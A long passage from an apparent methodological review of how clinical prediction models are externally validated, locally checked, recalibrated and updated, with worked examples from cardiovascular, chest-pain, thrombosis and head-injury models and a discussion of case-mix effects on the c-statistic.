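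Their other example shows a clearer trade-off. It used 20 cohorts with 10,873 patients, simulated to resemble real ones, and the outcome was atrial fibrillation. Selecting for average error gave a c-statistic of 0.62 with a prediction interval from 0.46 to 0.75, so the model might rank patients worse than chance in some new cohorts. Selecting only for stability gave a c-statistic of 0.58 with an interval from 0.51 to 0.65. The stable model is less likely to do worse than chance, but it discriminates weakly everywhere. No selection rule can make up for predictors that carry little information or whose effects really differ between places.

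The procedure also tries many models on the same data, so it can overfit. De Jong and colleagues suggest running the whole selection inside a further round of bootstrapping or cross-validation, which takes much more computation. They intend the method for models that hospitals cannot easily update. A hospital that can re-estimate the model on its own patients may prefer the more accurate version.

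### The record in cardiovascular medicine

The largest body of evidence on how performance varies concerns older models. Wessler and colleagues started with 1,382 cardiovascular models, published between 1990 and March 2015, from a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. In March 2017 they searched the papers that cited these models and found 2,030 external validations. They found no validations for 807 of the models, more than half.

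They measured the loss of discrimination as a share of the distance between the original c-statistic and 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.65 counts as a loss of 50%. The median loss was 11%, and in 81% of the validations that reported a c-statistic it was lower than in the development data. To see whether similarity mattered, clinicians wrote criteria for each of the 10 conditions with the most models. The criteria covered recruitment setting, eligibility, type of treatment, period and length of follow-up. Two clinicians then graded each pair of development and validation populations:

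| Relation between the populations | Validations | Median c-statistic | Median change in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | 0.78 | −3.7% |
| Related | 862 | 0.75 | −9.0% |
| Distantly related | 717 | 0.70 | −17.2% |

Results varied widely around the medians. In a quarter of the distantly related validations, models lost more than 42% of their discrimination, and in another quarter they lost none. Relatedness therefore predicts average performance across many models much better than it predicts the result of any one validation.

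A literature review is also limited by weaknesses in the studies it covers. Validations published in the same paper as the model showed better discrimination than those by independent researchers, even after Wessler and colleagues adjusted for relatedness and other factors. Weak methods in model development may also contribute to the losses. The full report on the project, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, rates 529 of 556 validated models as having a high risk of bias. Their median loss was 12%, compared with 0.9% for the 20 models at low risk, though the low-risk group is small.

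Only 53% of the validations assessed calibration, often with just a significance test, so Wessler and colleagues could not say how much calibration varied. Another review, *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, covers 112 validations of well-known cardiovascular risk models, of which only 41 directly reported calibration in a usable form. For 53 others, the reviewers had to ask authors for the figures or estimate them from tables and plots.

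*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) has since addressed part of this problem by introducing TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item reporting checklist for research that uses data from several hospitals, regions or studies. Researchers who follow it explain how they quantified differences in performance, and report performance for each hospital or study as well as overall. The checklist does not prescribe a method for quantifying these differences, so a paper can follow it without giving a prediction interval.

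Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, avoided the gaps in published reports by running the validations themselves. They took 674 models for acute coronary syndrome, heart failure and the prevention of cardiovascular disease from the same registry, and tried to test them on patient data from 17 publicly available clinical trials. They could test only 104, mainly because the trials had not recorded the necessary variables. These 104 models gave 158 combinations of a model and a trial.

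The median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the trials. About half of this loss came from the narrower range of patients in the trials. Clinicians graded how related each pair was without seeing the model's original c-statistic or the outcome rates. The median loss of discrimination was 30% in related cohorts and 55% in distantly related ones. The median calibration slope was 0.77 in related cohorts and 0.59 in distantly related ones, so predictions were too extreme in both. The typical calibration error was about half the average risk in each group.

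Gulati and colleagues then asked whether using the models could do harm. They called a model potentially harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of the better default policy, treating everyone or treating no one. If 10% of patients in a trial had the outcome, they checked risk thresholds from 5% to 20%, which is half to twice the outcome frequency. They also updated each model in three ways. The table gives the share of 132 validations in which the model was potentially harmful:

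| Version of the model | Threshold at half the outcome frequency | Threshold equal to it | Threshold at twice the outcome frequency | At any threshold in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| New intercept | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| New intercept and slope | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All coefficients re-estimated | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

The models did best at a threshold equal to the outcome frequency. At that threshold, treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of zero, so even a mediocre model can do better. Treating everyone is already a good policy at lower thresholds, as is treating no one at higher thresholds, so a model with inaccurate risks easily does worse.

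The figure of 91% overstates the danger in practice, because a model counts as potentially harmful if it does worse than the default policy at any one threshold in the range, even one no doctor would use. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the trials were old and enrolled a narrow selection of patients. The gains from updating are probably overestimated, because they were measured in the same patients whose data were used for the updates. The study could also rarely test a model in more than one trial, so it shows how widely performance varies across cardiovascular models, but not how much any one model's performance varies from place to place.

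### Why a pass in one cohort does not guarantee the next

A single validation result is weak evidence about how much a model's performance varies across settings. Suppose a model's true c-statistic averages 0.70 across hospitals, with a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.04, and a validator counts 0.70 or higher as a pass. The model would fail in half of all hospitals, but a large validation in one randomly chosen hospital would have an even chance of passing, and validations in two would both pass one time in four. The true c-statistics of two randomly chosen hospitals would differ by more than 0.11 about one time in 20.

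Researchers rarely choose validation cohorts at random. They use data they can obtain, which often come from places like their own. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading this can be in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*. They had data from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan on patients who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They built models in each cohort to predict recurrence within five years, then tested them in the other cohorts. They analysed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy, with five cohorts in each analysis.

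One study measured the difference between two cohorts by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their joint distributions of patient characteristics and outcomes. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The study measured calibration error as the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk. This error tended to be larger when the cohorts differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy.

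The surgery-alone model from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore is the clearest case. Only 22% of its patients were alive without recurrence after five years, compared with 25% in Rotterdam and 24% in Yokohama, and the model's average error in both cities was below 10 percentage points. In Graz, Austria, where 62% of patients were free of recurrence, the error was almost 35 points. If the researchers had validated the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, they would have seen it perform well on two continents and had no sign that it would fail in Graz.

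Some of the correlation is expected, since a model built where most patients relapse will usually overestimate risk where most do not. The 20 pairs in each analysis also come from only five cohorts, so they are not independent and the correlations are less certain than they appear. Neither point weakens the warning, because outcome frequencies do differ this much between hospitals that treat the same disease, and someone who has validated a model in one or two cohorts cannot tell whether the next will be similar.

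A model that is well calibrated in a similar cohort may still not be useful there. The model from Graz was well calibrated in Cleveland, another cohort with a low risk of recurrence. But it predicted a risk between 20% and 45% for almost every patient, and its net benefit was hardly different from that of treating everyone.

Bertsimas and colleagues tried to build models that would work better on average by weighting patients so that the mix of risks matched a published meta-analysis. This reduced the average calibration error for three of the five surgery-alone cohorts and four of the five with chemotherapy, but barely changed discrimination. They also tested a simpler approach, in which a hospital picks the existing model from the cohort whose five-year recurrence rate is closest to its own. In every surgery-alone cohort, the model chosen this way had the lowest or second-lowest calibration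 error. The hospital needs to know only its own recurrence rate, and it gets a model suited to its patients, even if that model would perform badly elsewhere.

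## Validity for one named place and use

A hospital that picks the model best suited to its own patients does not need that model to work elsewhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, conclude that researchers should stop treating broad generalisability as the main test of a model. In their hypothetical example, hospital A uses a model to identify patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and a prospective study there finds that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor predictions because, unlike hospital A, it has no policy on antibiotic use, but hospital A still has good reason to keep using the model.

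A hospital can find out whether a model works for its own patients by testing it on them, without needing evidence that it works everywhere. Requiring a model to work everywhere also has a drawback, because much of what predicts an outcome depends on local practice. For example, many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death is largely predicting that decision. A single model for every hospital has to average over such differences, and Futoma and colleagues argue that the result is often a model that performs moderately in many places rather than well in one.

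The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) reports that simple intensive-care models trained only on local data often outperformed complex models trained elsewhere. But in Pike's study, models trained on 204 hospitals could use local measurement habits to improve predictions even in hospitals left out of training. Futoma and colleagues accept that broad generalisability may be feasible in some areas, such as detecting diabetic eye disease from images.

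### T-MACS in one hospital, in two and across the UK

Sperrin and colleagues turn this view into a rule for validators, which they call targeted validation. The validator first names the model's intended population, setting and use, then looks for data that match. They consider it meaningless to call a model "validated" without saying for whom.

If only Hospital A in Manchester intends to use T-MACS, a decision aid for chest pain, the validator needs a representative sample of Hospital A's patients, and results from other hospitals add little. If the developers built the model on Hospital A's own data, a thorough internal validation can be enough, because the development population is also the target population.

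Sperrin and colleagues say that developers can rely on internal validation only if the development sample is large enough and they limit overfitting and repeat every model-building step when they estimate optimism. Developers should also check performance in subgroups, such as patients from different periods. Even then, internal validation cannot reveal a problem that affects all the development data, such as research staff recording symptoms more carefully than busy clinicians do.

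Collins and colleagues also consider journals' demand for an external validation with every new model outdated. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, add that this demand may encourage developers to report one favourable result from a single setting.

If Hospital B in London then wants to use T-MACS, it needs its own validation because its target population is different. Using T-MACS in every UK hospital would require data from many of them and an estimate of how much performance varies between hospitals. If it varies little, Sperrin and colleagues would have some confidence that T-MACS will also work in UK hospitals that did not contribute data. They consider a validation in Australia and New Zealand weak evidence for the UK, but very valuable to a hospital in Auckland.

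This last judgement conflicts with the clinical definition, under which success in distant and varied places is the best reason to trust a model in an untested one. Reynard and colleagues cite acceptable results for T-MACS from the UK, Australasia, Thailand and Norway. These results make it less likely that T-MACS depends on some peculiarity of Manchester. But a London hospital needs to know how many of its own low-risk patients, as a share, turn out to have a heart attack, and these results do not show that.

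### The validation gap

If Hospital B has too few past records to test T-MACS, researchers might test it in Hospital C instead. Sperrin and colleagues use the term "validation gap" for the difference between the population and setting of the test and those of the intended use. They recommend describing the gap in words, by comparing the settings, case mix and eligibility criteria. With enough data, researchers can also weight Hospital C's patients to resemble Hospital B's, using the method of Steingrimsson and colleagues, and state the assumptions this requires.

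Patients with very large weights are of kinds that are rare in Hospital C, and the model may predict badly for such patients in Hospital B. Weighting cannot correct for every difference between the hospitals. For example, the equal-risk condition fails if their troponin analysers give different readings.

A gap in time always remains, because a hospital can only start using a model after someone has validated it.

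### Local checks, repeated over time

Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that no validation is final because patients differ between places, measurements differ, and both change over time. In a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of tumours were malignant at specialist cancer centres and 10% at the other centres. In another study, the recorded share of women using hormonal therapy varied from about 0 to 20% between clinicians, who disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Measuring more carefully than was done in the development data can even make a model's predictions worse.

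EuroSCORE's calibration worsened over time in Great Britain and Ireland. Researchers examined 317,292 heart operations performed there between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. At the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%, so the observed/expected ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the worsening calibration.

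Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model before using it and again at intervals. The hospital can first test the model on past records and then run it in silent mode, in which staff compare its predictions for current patients with the outcomes but do not use the predictions in care.

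Youssef and colleagues think validity at the place of use matters most for models whose predictors reflect how a hospital operates. They would ask how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients, care and data collection differ among the three.

Other researchers have adopted the local checks but kept external validation. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends internal, local and silent validation for a model that one institution will use, and external validation across institutions for wider use. *From bedside to bench* (2026) acknowledges that no tool is ever fully validated, but describes external validation as essential for any tool intended for use beyond its development setting.

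The measures that suit this view are local calibration, especially near the risk threshold in use, and net benefit at that threshold. For T-MACS, the threshold for sending patients home is 2%, so one missed heart attack counts as much as 49 unnecessary admissions. Suppose 1,000 patients come to Hospital B with chest pain and 69 have a heart attack, matching the 6.9% Reynard and colleagues report for the first 1,033 patients treated with T-MACS. Suppose also T-MACS puts 400 of the 1,000 patients in the lowest band.

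| Policy | Heart attacks among the 400 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | | 69/1,000 − (931/1,000) × 1/49 = 0.050 |
| Use T-MACS | 1 | 68/1,000 − (532/1,000) × 1/49 = 0.057 |
| Use T-MACS | 8 | 61/1,000 − (539/1,000) × 1/49 = 0.050 |

If T-MACS misses eight heart attacks, the true risk in the lowest band is 2%, and the model is no better than admitting everyone. Its usefulness therefore depends on a few patients in every thousand, so Hospital B needs a lot of data to tell whether it is worth using.

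Many American hospitals now check at least some of their predictive models locally. According to ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 82% evaluated models for accuracy and 79% monitored them after introducing them. But ASTP found that fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models, and an accuracy evaluation need not include calibration or net benefit.

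*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) describes a test at four US health systems, including a large safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Each site collected data on its own patients, but only after it began using the model, when alerts may already have changed how doctors treated them. Running the model in silent mode, where clinicians don't see its alerts, avoids this problem.

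### Updating a model

A hospital that finds a model miscalibrated can adjust it instead of discarding it. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers and found broad agreement that researchers should try to update a reasonable model before they build a new one. Updating is most useful for a model that ranks patients well but gives inaccurate risks, because a new intercept or a rescaled slope changes the risks without changing the ranking.

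The table shows the options for T-MACS, from the smallest change to the largest. The patient numbers in the last two rows assume that 6.9% of patients have a heart attack.

| Update | Numbers to estimate | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | 1 | The frequency of the outcome and the model's average prediction |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | Predictions and outcomes for individual patients |
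| All coefficients re-estimated | 8 | About 70 heart attacks, or 1,000 patients, by the rule of ten cases per predictor |
| Eight predictors added | 16 | At least 170 heart attacks, or 2,464 patients, in the plan of Reynard and colleagues |

A new intercept corrects for a difference in baseline risk. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a model for antibiotic resistance, lets users at outside hospitals enter their local resistance rate, and the software then applies the same correction as in the flu example.

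Rescaling the slope also corrects predictions that are too extreme. The hospital fits the regression that measures the calibration slope and uses it to calculate new risks. If the local data give an intercept of −0.6 and a slope of 0.8, the risk for the patient with no signs and a troponin of 5 rises from 1.3% to 1.7%. The risk for the patient who also has sweating and an abnormal ECG falls from 37% to 26%.

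Neither update corrects the model if a single predictor has a different effect locally. The hospital has to re-estimate coefficients, which requires more patients and often shrinkage to limit overfitting. Binuya and colleagues describe a closed testing procedure that selects the smallest update that significantly improves the model's fit. In Gulati and colleagues' cardiovascular validations, re-estimating every coefficient reduced potential harm little more than adjusting the intercept and slope did.

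Updating can also be continuous. Reynard and colleagues planned to compare recalibration of T-MACS with a Bayesian method that revises the coefficients as new patients arrive and gives less weight to data from earlier patients. Patient representatives wanted human oversight at first, so the team planned to update the model every three months for a year and after every patient from then on.

### Small hospitals and many versions

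A small hospital may not have enough data to validate a model locally. Chest pain accounts for about 6% of emergency attendances in England and Wales, so a hospital with 6,000 attendances a year would see about 360 such patients, and about 25 of them would have a heart attack. A common rule of thumb is that a validation study should include at least 100 patients with the outcome. The hospital would need four years to collect them, and the model's performance could change in that time.

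Recalibration needs fewer patients than validation, but it can be impossible with a small sample. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) describes a simulation of recalibration with 100 or 500 local patients. When 3% of patients have the outcome, about one in 20 samples of 100 contains no cases, which makes it impossible to estimate a new intercept.

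*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (2026) examines a readmission score at an academic hospital and two satellite hospitals in mainly rural parts of Tennessee. It proposes data augmentation, which enlarges a hospital's own sample. Another option is Bayesian updating, which combines the published coefficients with the available local data. Both methods make a small hospital depend more on evidence from elsewhere, so it still has to judge whether that evidence applies to its patients.

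Local validation takes resources as well as enough patients. According to a University of Minnesota summary of a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 61% evaluated their predictive models for accuracy, and better-resourced hospitals were more likely to do so.

If every hospital updates its model, someone has to track where each version came from and maintain it, which Sperrin and colleagues accept is a challenge. Two hospitals with different versions could also give the same patient different risk estimates, and a patient who moves between them might get conflicting advice. Youssef and colleagues point out that software teams routinely monitor and retrain many deployed models, but small hospitals rarely employ such teams.

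### Against recalibration by reflex

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model before finding out why it is miscalibrated. One of them, Nigam Shah, also co-wrote the proposal for recurring local validation.

In their example, researchers build a model for cancer recurrence at hospital A. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated because its pathologists assess tumours differently, and recalibrates it. If most hospitals assess tumours as hospital A does, the original model is better almost everywhere. If most assess them as hospital B does, the recalibrated model is better. If both approaches are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its pathology, regardless of location. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's approach, the original model will soon be better even at hospital B.

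Swaminathan and colleagues also question what "local" means, since patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. They think it is infeasible to validate a sepsis model separately at each of the roughly 5,000 US hospitals with an intensive care unit, many of which have fewer than five beds.

Knowing why predictors behave differently between settings can spare hospitals some of this work. For example, in prostate cancer models, family history has a larger coefficient in data from ordinary clinics than in research data, probably because clinicians record only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative, while research staff record every case. Any clinic can use this finding to choose a model without collecting new data.

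Adjusting a model using only the local outcome rate can make its predictions less accurate. Suppose T-MACS is well calibrated in a hospital where 6.9% of patients have a heart attack, and a second hospital has a rate of 12%. This shortcut would multiply every patient's odds by 1.84, raising a predicted risk of 1.3% to 2.4% and moving that patient out of the lowest risk band. But if the rate is higher only because more patients have abnormal ECGs and high troponin, T-MACS already predicts higher risks for those patients, and the true risk for the patient without these signs is still 1.3%. Comparing the outcome rate with the model's average prediction for local patients would have shown that no correction was necessary.

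Successful use of a model can also make it look miscalibrated. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. In the next local validation, 10% have the outcome, and recalibration lowers the prediction to 10%. If doctors then stop treating these patients, the risk returns to 20%. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe the apparent miscalibration, and Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating models in this situation.

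Looking for the cause takes expertise and good data, as Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not always succeed. The study of hospital stays after lung surgery, for instance, could not separate the effects of several differences between two hospitals. If the error is large enough to change decisions, a provisional correction may be safer than waiting, because doctors would meanwhile be using risk estimates they know to be wrong.

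### Models that rely on accidental patterns

A model that works only locally may be relying on a pattern with no medical meaning. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its c-statistic was 0.78 on a random part of the data. It fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, hardly better than chance, when they also matched them on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the request. The model had apparently learned how the hospitals handled patients with suspected fractures, which the doctors who ordered the scans already knew.

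Internal validation would not expose this, because the same pattern is present in all the data. Futoma and colleagues therefore want hospitals to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons. They cite a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because they received more intensive care. A model that predicted a low risk for them would be well calibrated and pass a silent test, but doctors who used it to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that kept the risk low.

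Futoma and colleagues would let developers keep some local patterns in a model, because information about local practice often predicts outcomes well, but they want staff to know which patterns the model depends on. If hospital A ended its antibiotic policy, staff who knew that the infection model relied on the policy could update the model at once, whereas staff who only monitored the model's performance would find out after its predictions had started to fail.

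## Does a drop in performance come from the model or from different patients?

A model may predict worse in a hospital's own patients than in the data used to develop it. Researchers disagree on whether this always means that the model transports poorly. Under the clinical definition it does, because that definition concerns the accuracy of the unchanged model in the new patients. Ploddi and colleagues require a model to maintain its performance, so they would also say that it transports poorly.

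Other researchers attribute to the model only the part of the drop in performance that case mix does not explain. *External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) distinguishes incorrect coefficients, which make a model invalid, from a different case mix, which can also change its measured performance. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) states that a difference in case mix does not affect a model's validity.

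### How case mix changes the c-statistic

Suppose that the risks a model predicts are exactly right in two hospitals. In one, half of the patients have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 80%. In the other, half have a risk of 40% and half have a risk of 60%. The table shows 100 patients from each hospital, of whom 50 have the outcome. Each hospital therefore has 2,500 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, and a pair with equal risks counts as half correct.

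| | Risks of 20% and 80% | Risks of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 40 higher-risk, 10 lower-risk | 30 higher-risk, 20 lower-risk |
| Patients without the outcome | 10 higher-risk, 40 lower-risk | 20 higher-risk, 30 lower-risk |
| Pairs in the right order | 40 × 40 = 1,600 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Pairs with equal risks | 40 × 10 + 10 × 40 = 800 | 30 × 20 + 20 × 30 = 1,200 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 10 × 10 = 100 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
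| c-statistic | (1,600 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.80 | (900 + 600) / 2,500 = 0.60 |

The model is perfectly calibrated and the average risk is 50% in both hospitals. The c-statistic differs only because the patients in the second hospital are more alike. Researchers usually measure this variation by the standard deviation of the linear predictor, which is 1.39 in the first hospital and 0.41 in the second.

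The c-statistic therefore has an upper limit even for a perfect model. *Calculate the model-based concordance*, from the prediction software documentation of the health-records research network OHDSI, gives an example with 100 risks drawn at random between 0 and 1. If all of those risks were exactly right, the c-statistic would be only 0.83.

### Benchmarks for the c-statistic

Vergouwe and colleagues proposed benchmark values to separate the effect of case mix from that of incorrect coefficients. Nieboer and colleagues describe two for the c-statistic. The first is the c-statistic expected in the new patients if the model is correct for them. To calculate it, the validator simulates outcomes from each patient's predicted risk, so that a patient with a 30% risk has the outcome in about 30 of every 100 simulations. This benchmark reflects the case mix but does not depend on the patients' actual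 outcomes. The second is the c-statistic of a model with the same predictors but with coefficients re-estimated in the new patients. It shows roughly how well those predictors could perform there.

In 2016 David van Klaveren and three colleagues replaced the simulation with a formula, which van Klaveren (2017), in *Heterogeneity in Prediction Research*, reprints. They call the result the model-based concordance:

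model-based concordance = sum over pairs of [higher risk × (1 − lower risk)] / sum over pairs of [chance that exactly one of the two patients has the outcome]

In a pair with risks of 0.8 and 0.2, the chance that only the higher-risk patient has the outcome is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that only the lower-risk patient has it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The pair adds 0.64 to the top of the formula and 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 to the bottom. Over all pairs within each of the two hospitals above, the formula gives 0.80 and 0.60. For survival models, the model-based concordance is the average over all pairs of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the absolute difference between the two patients' linear predictors.

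A second version of the measure, the calibrated model-based concordance, first corrects the predicted risks with the calibration intercept and slope from the new patients. A change in performance then has two parts:

effect of case mix = model-based concordance in the new patients − model-based concordance in the development data

effect of incorrect coefficients = calibrated model-based concordance in the new patients − model-based concordance in the new patients

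Three examples show how the parts of a drop in performance can differ. The first model predicts death or severe disability six months after a head injury from age, motor score (a rating of how the patient moves) and pupil reaction. Its developers used 1,118 patients from an international drug trial, and validators tested it on 1,041 patients from the trial's North American counterpart. The second, SYNTAX Score II, predicts death within four years of a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. It was developed in a trial and tested on 3,986 patients in a Japanese registry. The third, which van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) present in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, predicts death after a head injury. They built it on 1,716 patients in European hospitals and tested it on 3,135 patients elsewhere.

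| Model | Development data | New patients, if the model is correct | New patients, after calibration | Effect of case mix | Effect of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability or death after head injury | 0.749 | 0.767 | 0.774 | +0.018 | +0.007 |
| SYNTAX Score II | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.684 | +0.012 | −0.035 |
| Death after head injury | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Patients in the Japanese registry were more varied than those in the trial, so a correct model would have discriminated slightly better there. The loss due to the coefficients was therefore larger than the overall drop. The ordinary c-index fell only from 0.744 to 0.725. This index is also less reliable here because about 90% of patients were still alive when their follow-up ended, and in van Klaveren's simulations the ordinary c-index rose as this share increased.

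Small differences in performance can easily be due to chance. In simulated validations with 400 patients, the observed c-statistic had a standard deviation of 0.03 between samples, while the model-based concordance hardly varied. In the North American trial, the observed c-statistic of 0.779 had a confidence interval from 0.750 to 0.808, which includes the benchmark of 0.767, so the data are compatible with a model whose coefficients are exactly right.

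The benchmark also assumes that the model's predicted risks are correct. An overfitted model predicts risks that are too spread out, which makes the new patients look more varied than they are and raises the benchmark. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model with one predictor, whose values varied 1.5 times as much in the validation population but had only two thirds of the effect. The two changes cancelled out, and the typical c-statistic was 0.92 in both populations. The model-based concordance was 0.96, but the refitted benchmark was 0.92. The gap of 0.04 is evidence of miscalibration, since the model's coefficient was wrong. A hospital should not expect to recover it by updating the model, because changing the size of a single predictor's coefficient doesn't change how it ranks patients.

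### Falls that are harmless and rises that are not

A permutation test published in 2015 was designed to answer this question with a single p-value. The validator repeatedly shuffles patients between the development and validation samples, rebuilds the model each time and compares the resulting c-statistics with the observed one. If the observed value is unusually low, the validator is advised to revise the model before using it.

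Nieboer and colleagues found that the test can miss a wrong coefficient and can also raise an alarm when the coefficient is correct. In the simulation just described, where the coefficient was wrong, it raised an alarm in at most 3% of samples. In another simulation, the coefficient was correct but the patients were more alike, and the c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The test raised an alarm in 18% of these samples when each group had 40 patients, and in 39% when each had 200. These alarms reflected a real difference between the populations, but the model needed no revision.

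They then tested a three-predictor model for death within six months of a head injury on 14 other studies. It had a c-statistic of 0.71 in its development data. Four of the results were:

| Validation study | Observed c-statistic | Expected if the model is correct | Refitted model | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Revise |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Revise |
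| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | No alarm |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | No alarm |

The c-statistic fell by almost the same amount in SLIN and SAP, but for different reasons. The patients in SLIN were more alike than those in the development data, which explains nearly all of the fall. The patients in SAP were more varied, so the c-statistic should have risen. It did rise slightly in HIT I, but the model still did much worse than a correct one would have, which a validator looking only for a drop would have missed.

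In APOE, the model discriminated far better than in its development data, so it easily met a definition of transportability based on maintained performance. Nieboer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it was not transportable to APOE or seven other studies, because incorrect coefficients had a substantial influence in all eight. In five of them, the observed c-statistic was higher than expected, probably because the predictors had stronger effects than the model assumed. In those five studies, the model would have ranked patients well but given risks that were not extreme enough.

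### Measuring how different two groups of patients are

The benchmarks estimate how case mix affects performance. In their 2015 framework, Debray and colleagues start by measuring how much the case mix differs, which the clinical definition left to judgement. They count outcome frequency as part of case mix and suggest two methods for measuring the difference.

One is a **membership model**, which predicts which sample each patient came from. The regression that Steingrimsson and colleagues use to calculate their weights does this too, but a membership model uses the outcome as well as at least the original model's predictors. The result of interest is its c-statistic, which is close to 0.5 when the samples are alike.

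The other method compares the linear predictor in the two samples. A larger standard deviation in the validation sample means its patients are more varied, so discrimination should improve. A different mean shows that the model predicts the outcome to be more or less common.

The validator then measures the model's calibration and discrimination and interprets them in light of the first step, since a good result in very similar patients may show only reproducibility. *Transdiagnostic individualized clinically-based risk calculator for the automatic detection of individuals at-risk*, which describes a test of a psychosis model on American patients, takes a strict view and treats external validation as a test of transportability only if the case mix differs. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* reports a more recent use of the membership model, which included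 gender as well as the predictors and outcomes.

### The thrombosis study

Debray and colleagues illustrated the framework with data on suspected deep vein thrombosis. They built a model on 1,295 patients in primary care, using the D-dimer blood test and seven characteristics, such as a swollen calf and recent surgery, and tested it on three other samples.

| | Development | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
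|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with thrombosis | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Abnormal D-dimer | 69% | 72% | 46% | 52% |
| Calf difference of 3 cm or more | 43% | 41% | 30% | 24% |
| Membership c-statistic | | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Model's c-statistic | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
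| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Calibration-in-the-large is the calibration intercept, so a negative value means the model's predicted risks are too high. The membership model could barely distinguish sample 1 from the development data, and the linear predictor had almost the same mean (−1.72 and −1.75) and standard deviation (1.45 and 1.47) in both. Debray and colleagues therefore treat validation in sample 1 as a test of reproducibility. Patients in samples 2 and 3 were more varied, which explains why discrimination improved. Debray and colleagues judge the model reasonably transportable to both settings, although its predicted risks in sample 3 were too low and it needed a new intercept and slope there.

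A model can be poorly calibrated even in patients similar to those in the development data. The patients in sample 1 were the most similar, but their predicted risks were clearly too high. The intercept of −0.52 means that about 13% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a thrombosis. Sample 2, the least similar by the membership model, had almost perfect calibration-in-the-large.

This is possible because both methods mostly measure differences in the predictors. The patients in sample 1 had similar signs and test results, so the model predicted about as many cases as before, but 16% had a thrombosis instead of 22%. The membership model includes the outcome, but a difference of this size hardly helps it distinguish the samples. A regression using only the outcome would have a c-statistic of 0.53. Yet thrombosis was about a quarter less common, which matters a great deal for calibration.

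In Wan and colleagues' terms, P(Y | X) had changed but P(X) had not. When Debray and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients in sample 1, most were smaller. For a man with an abnormal D-dimer, a swollen calf and no leg injury, the original model gives a risk of 49% and the re-estimated one gives 34%. Some of the new coefficients were very imprecise, so these figures do not show which predictors' effects had changed. The cause may also be something the model leaves out, which Debray and colleagues mention as a general source of differences in baseline risk. They recommend a new intercept for sample 1.

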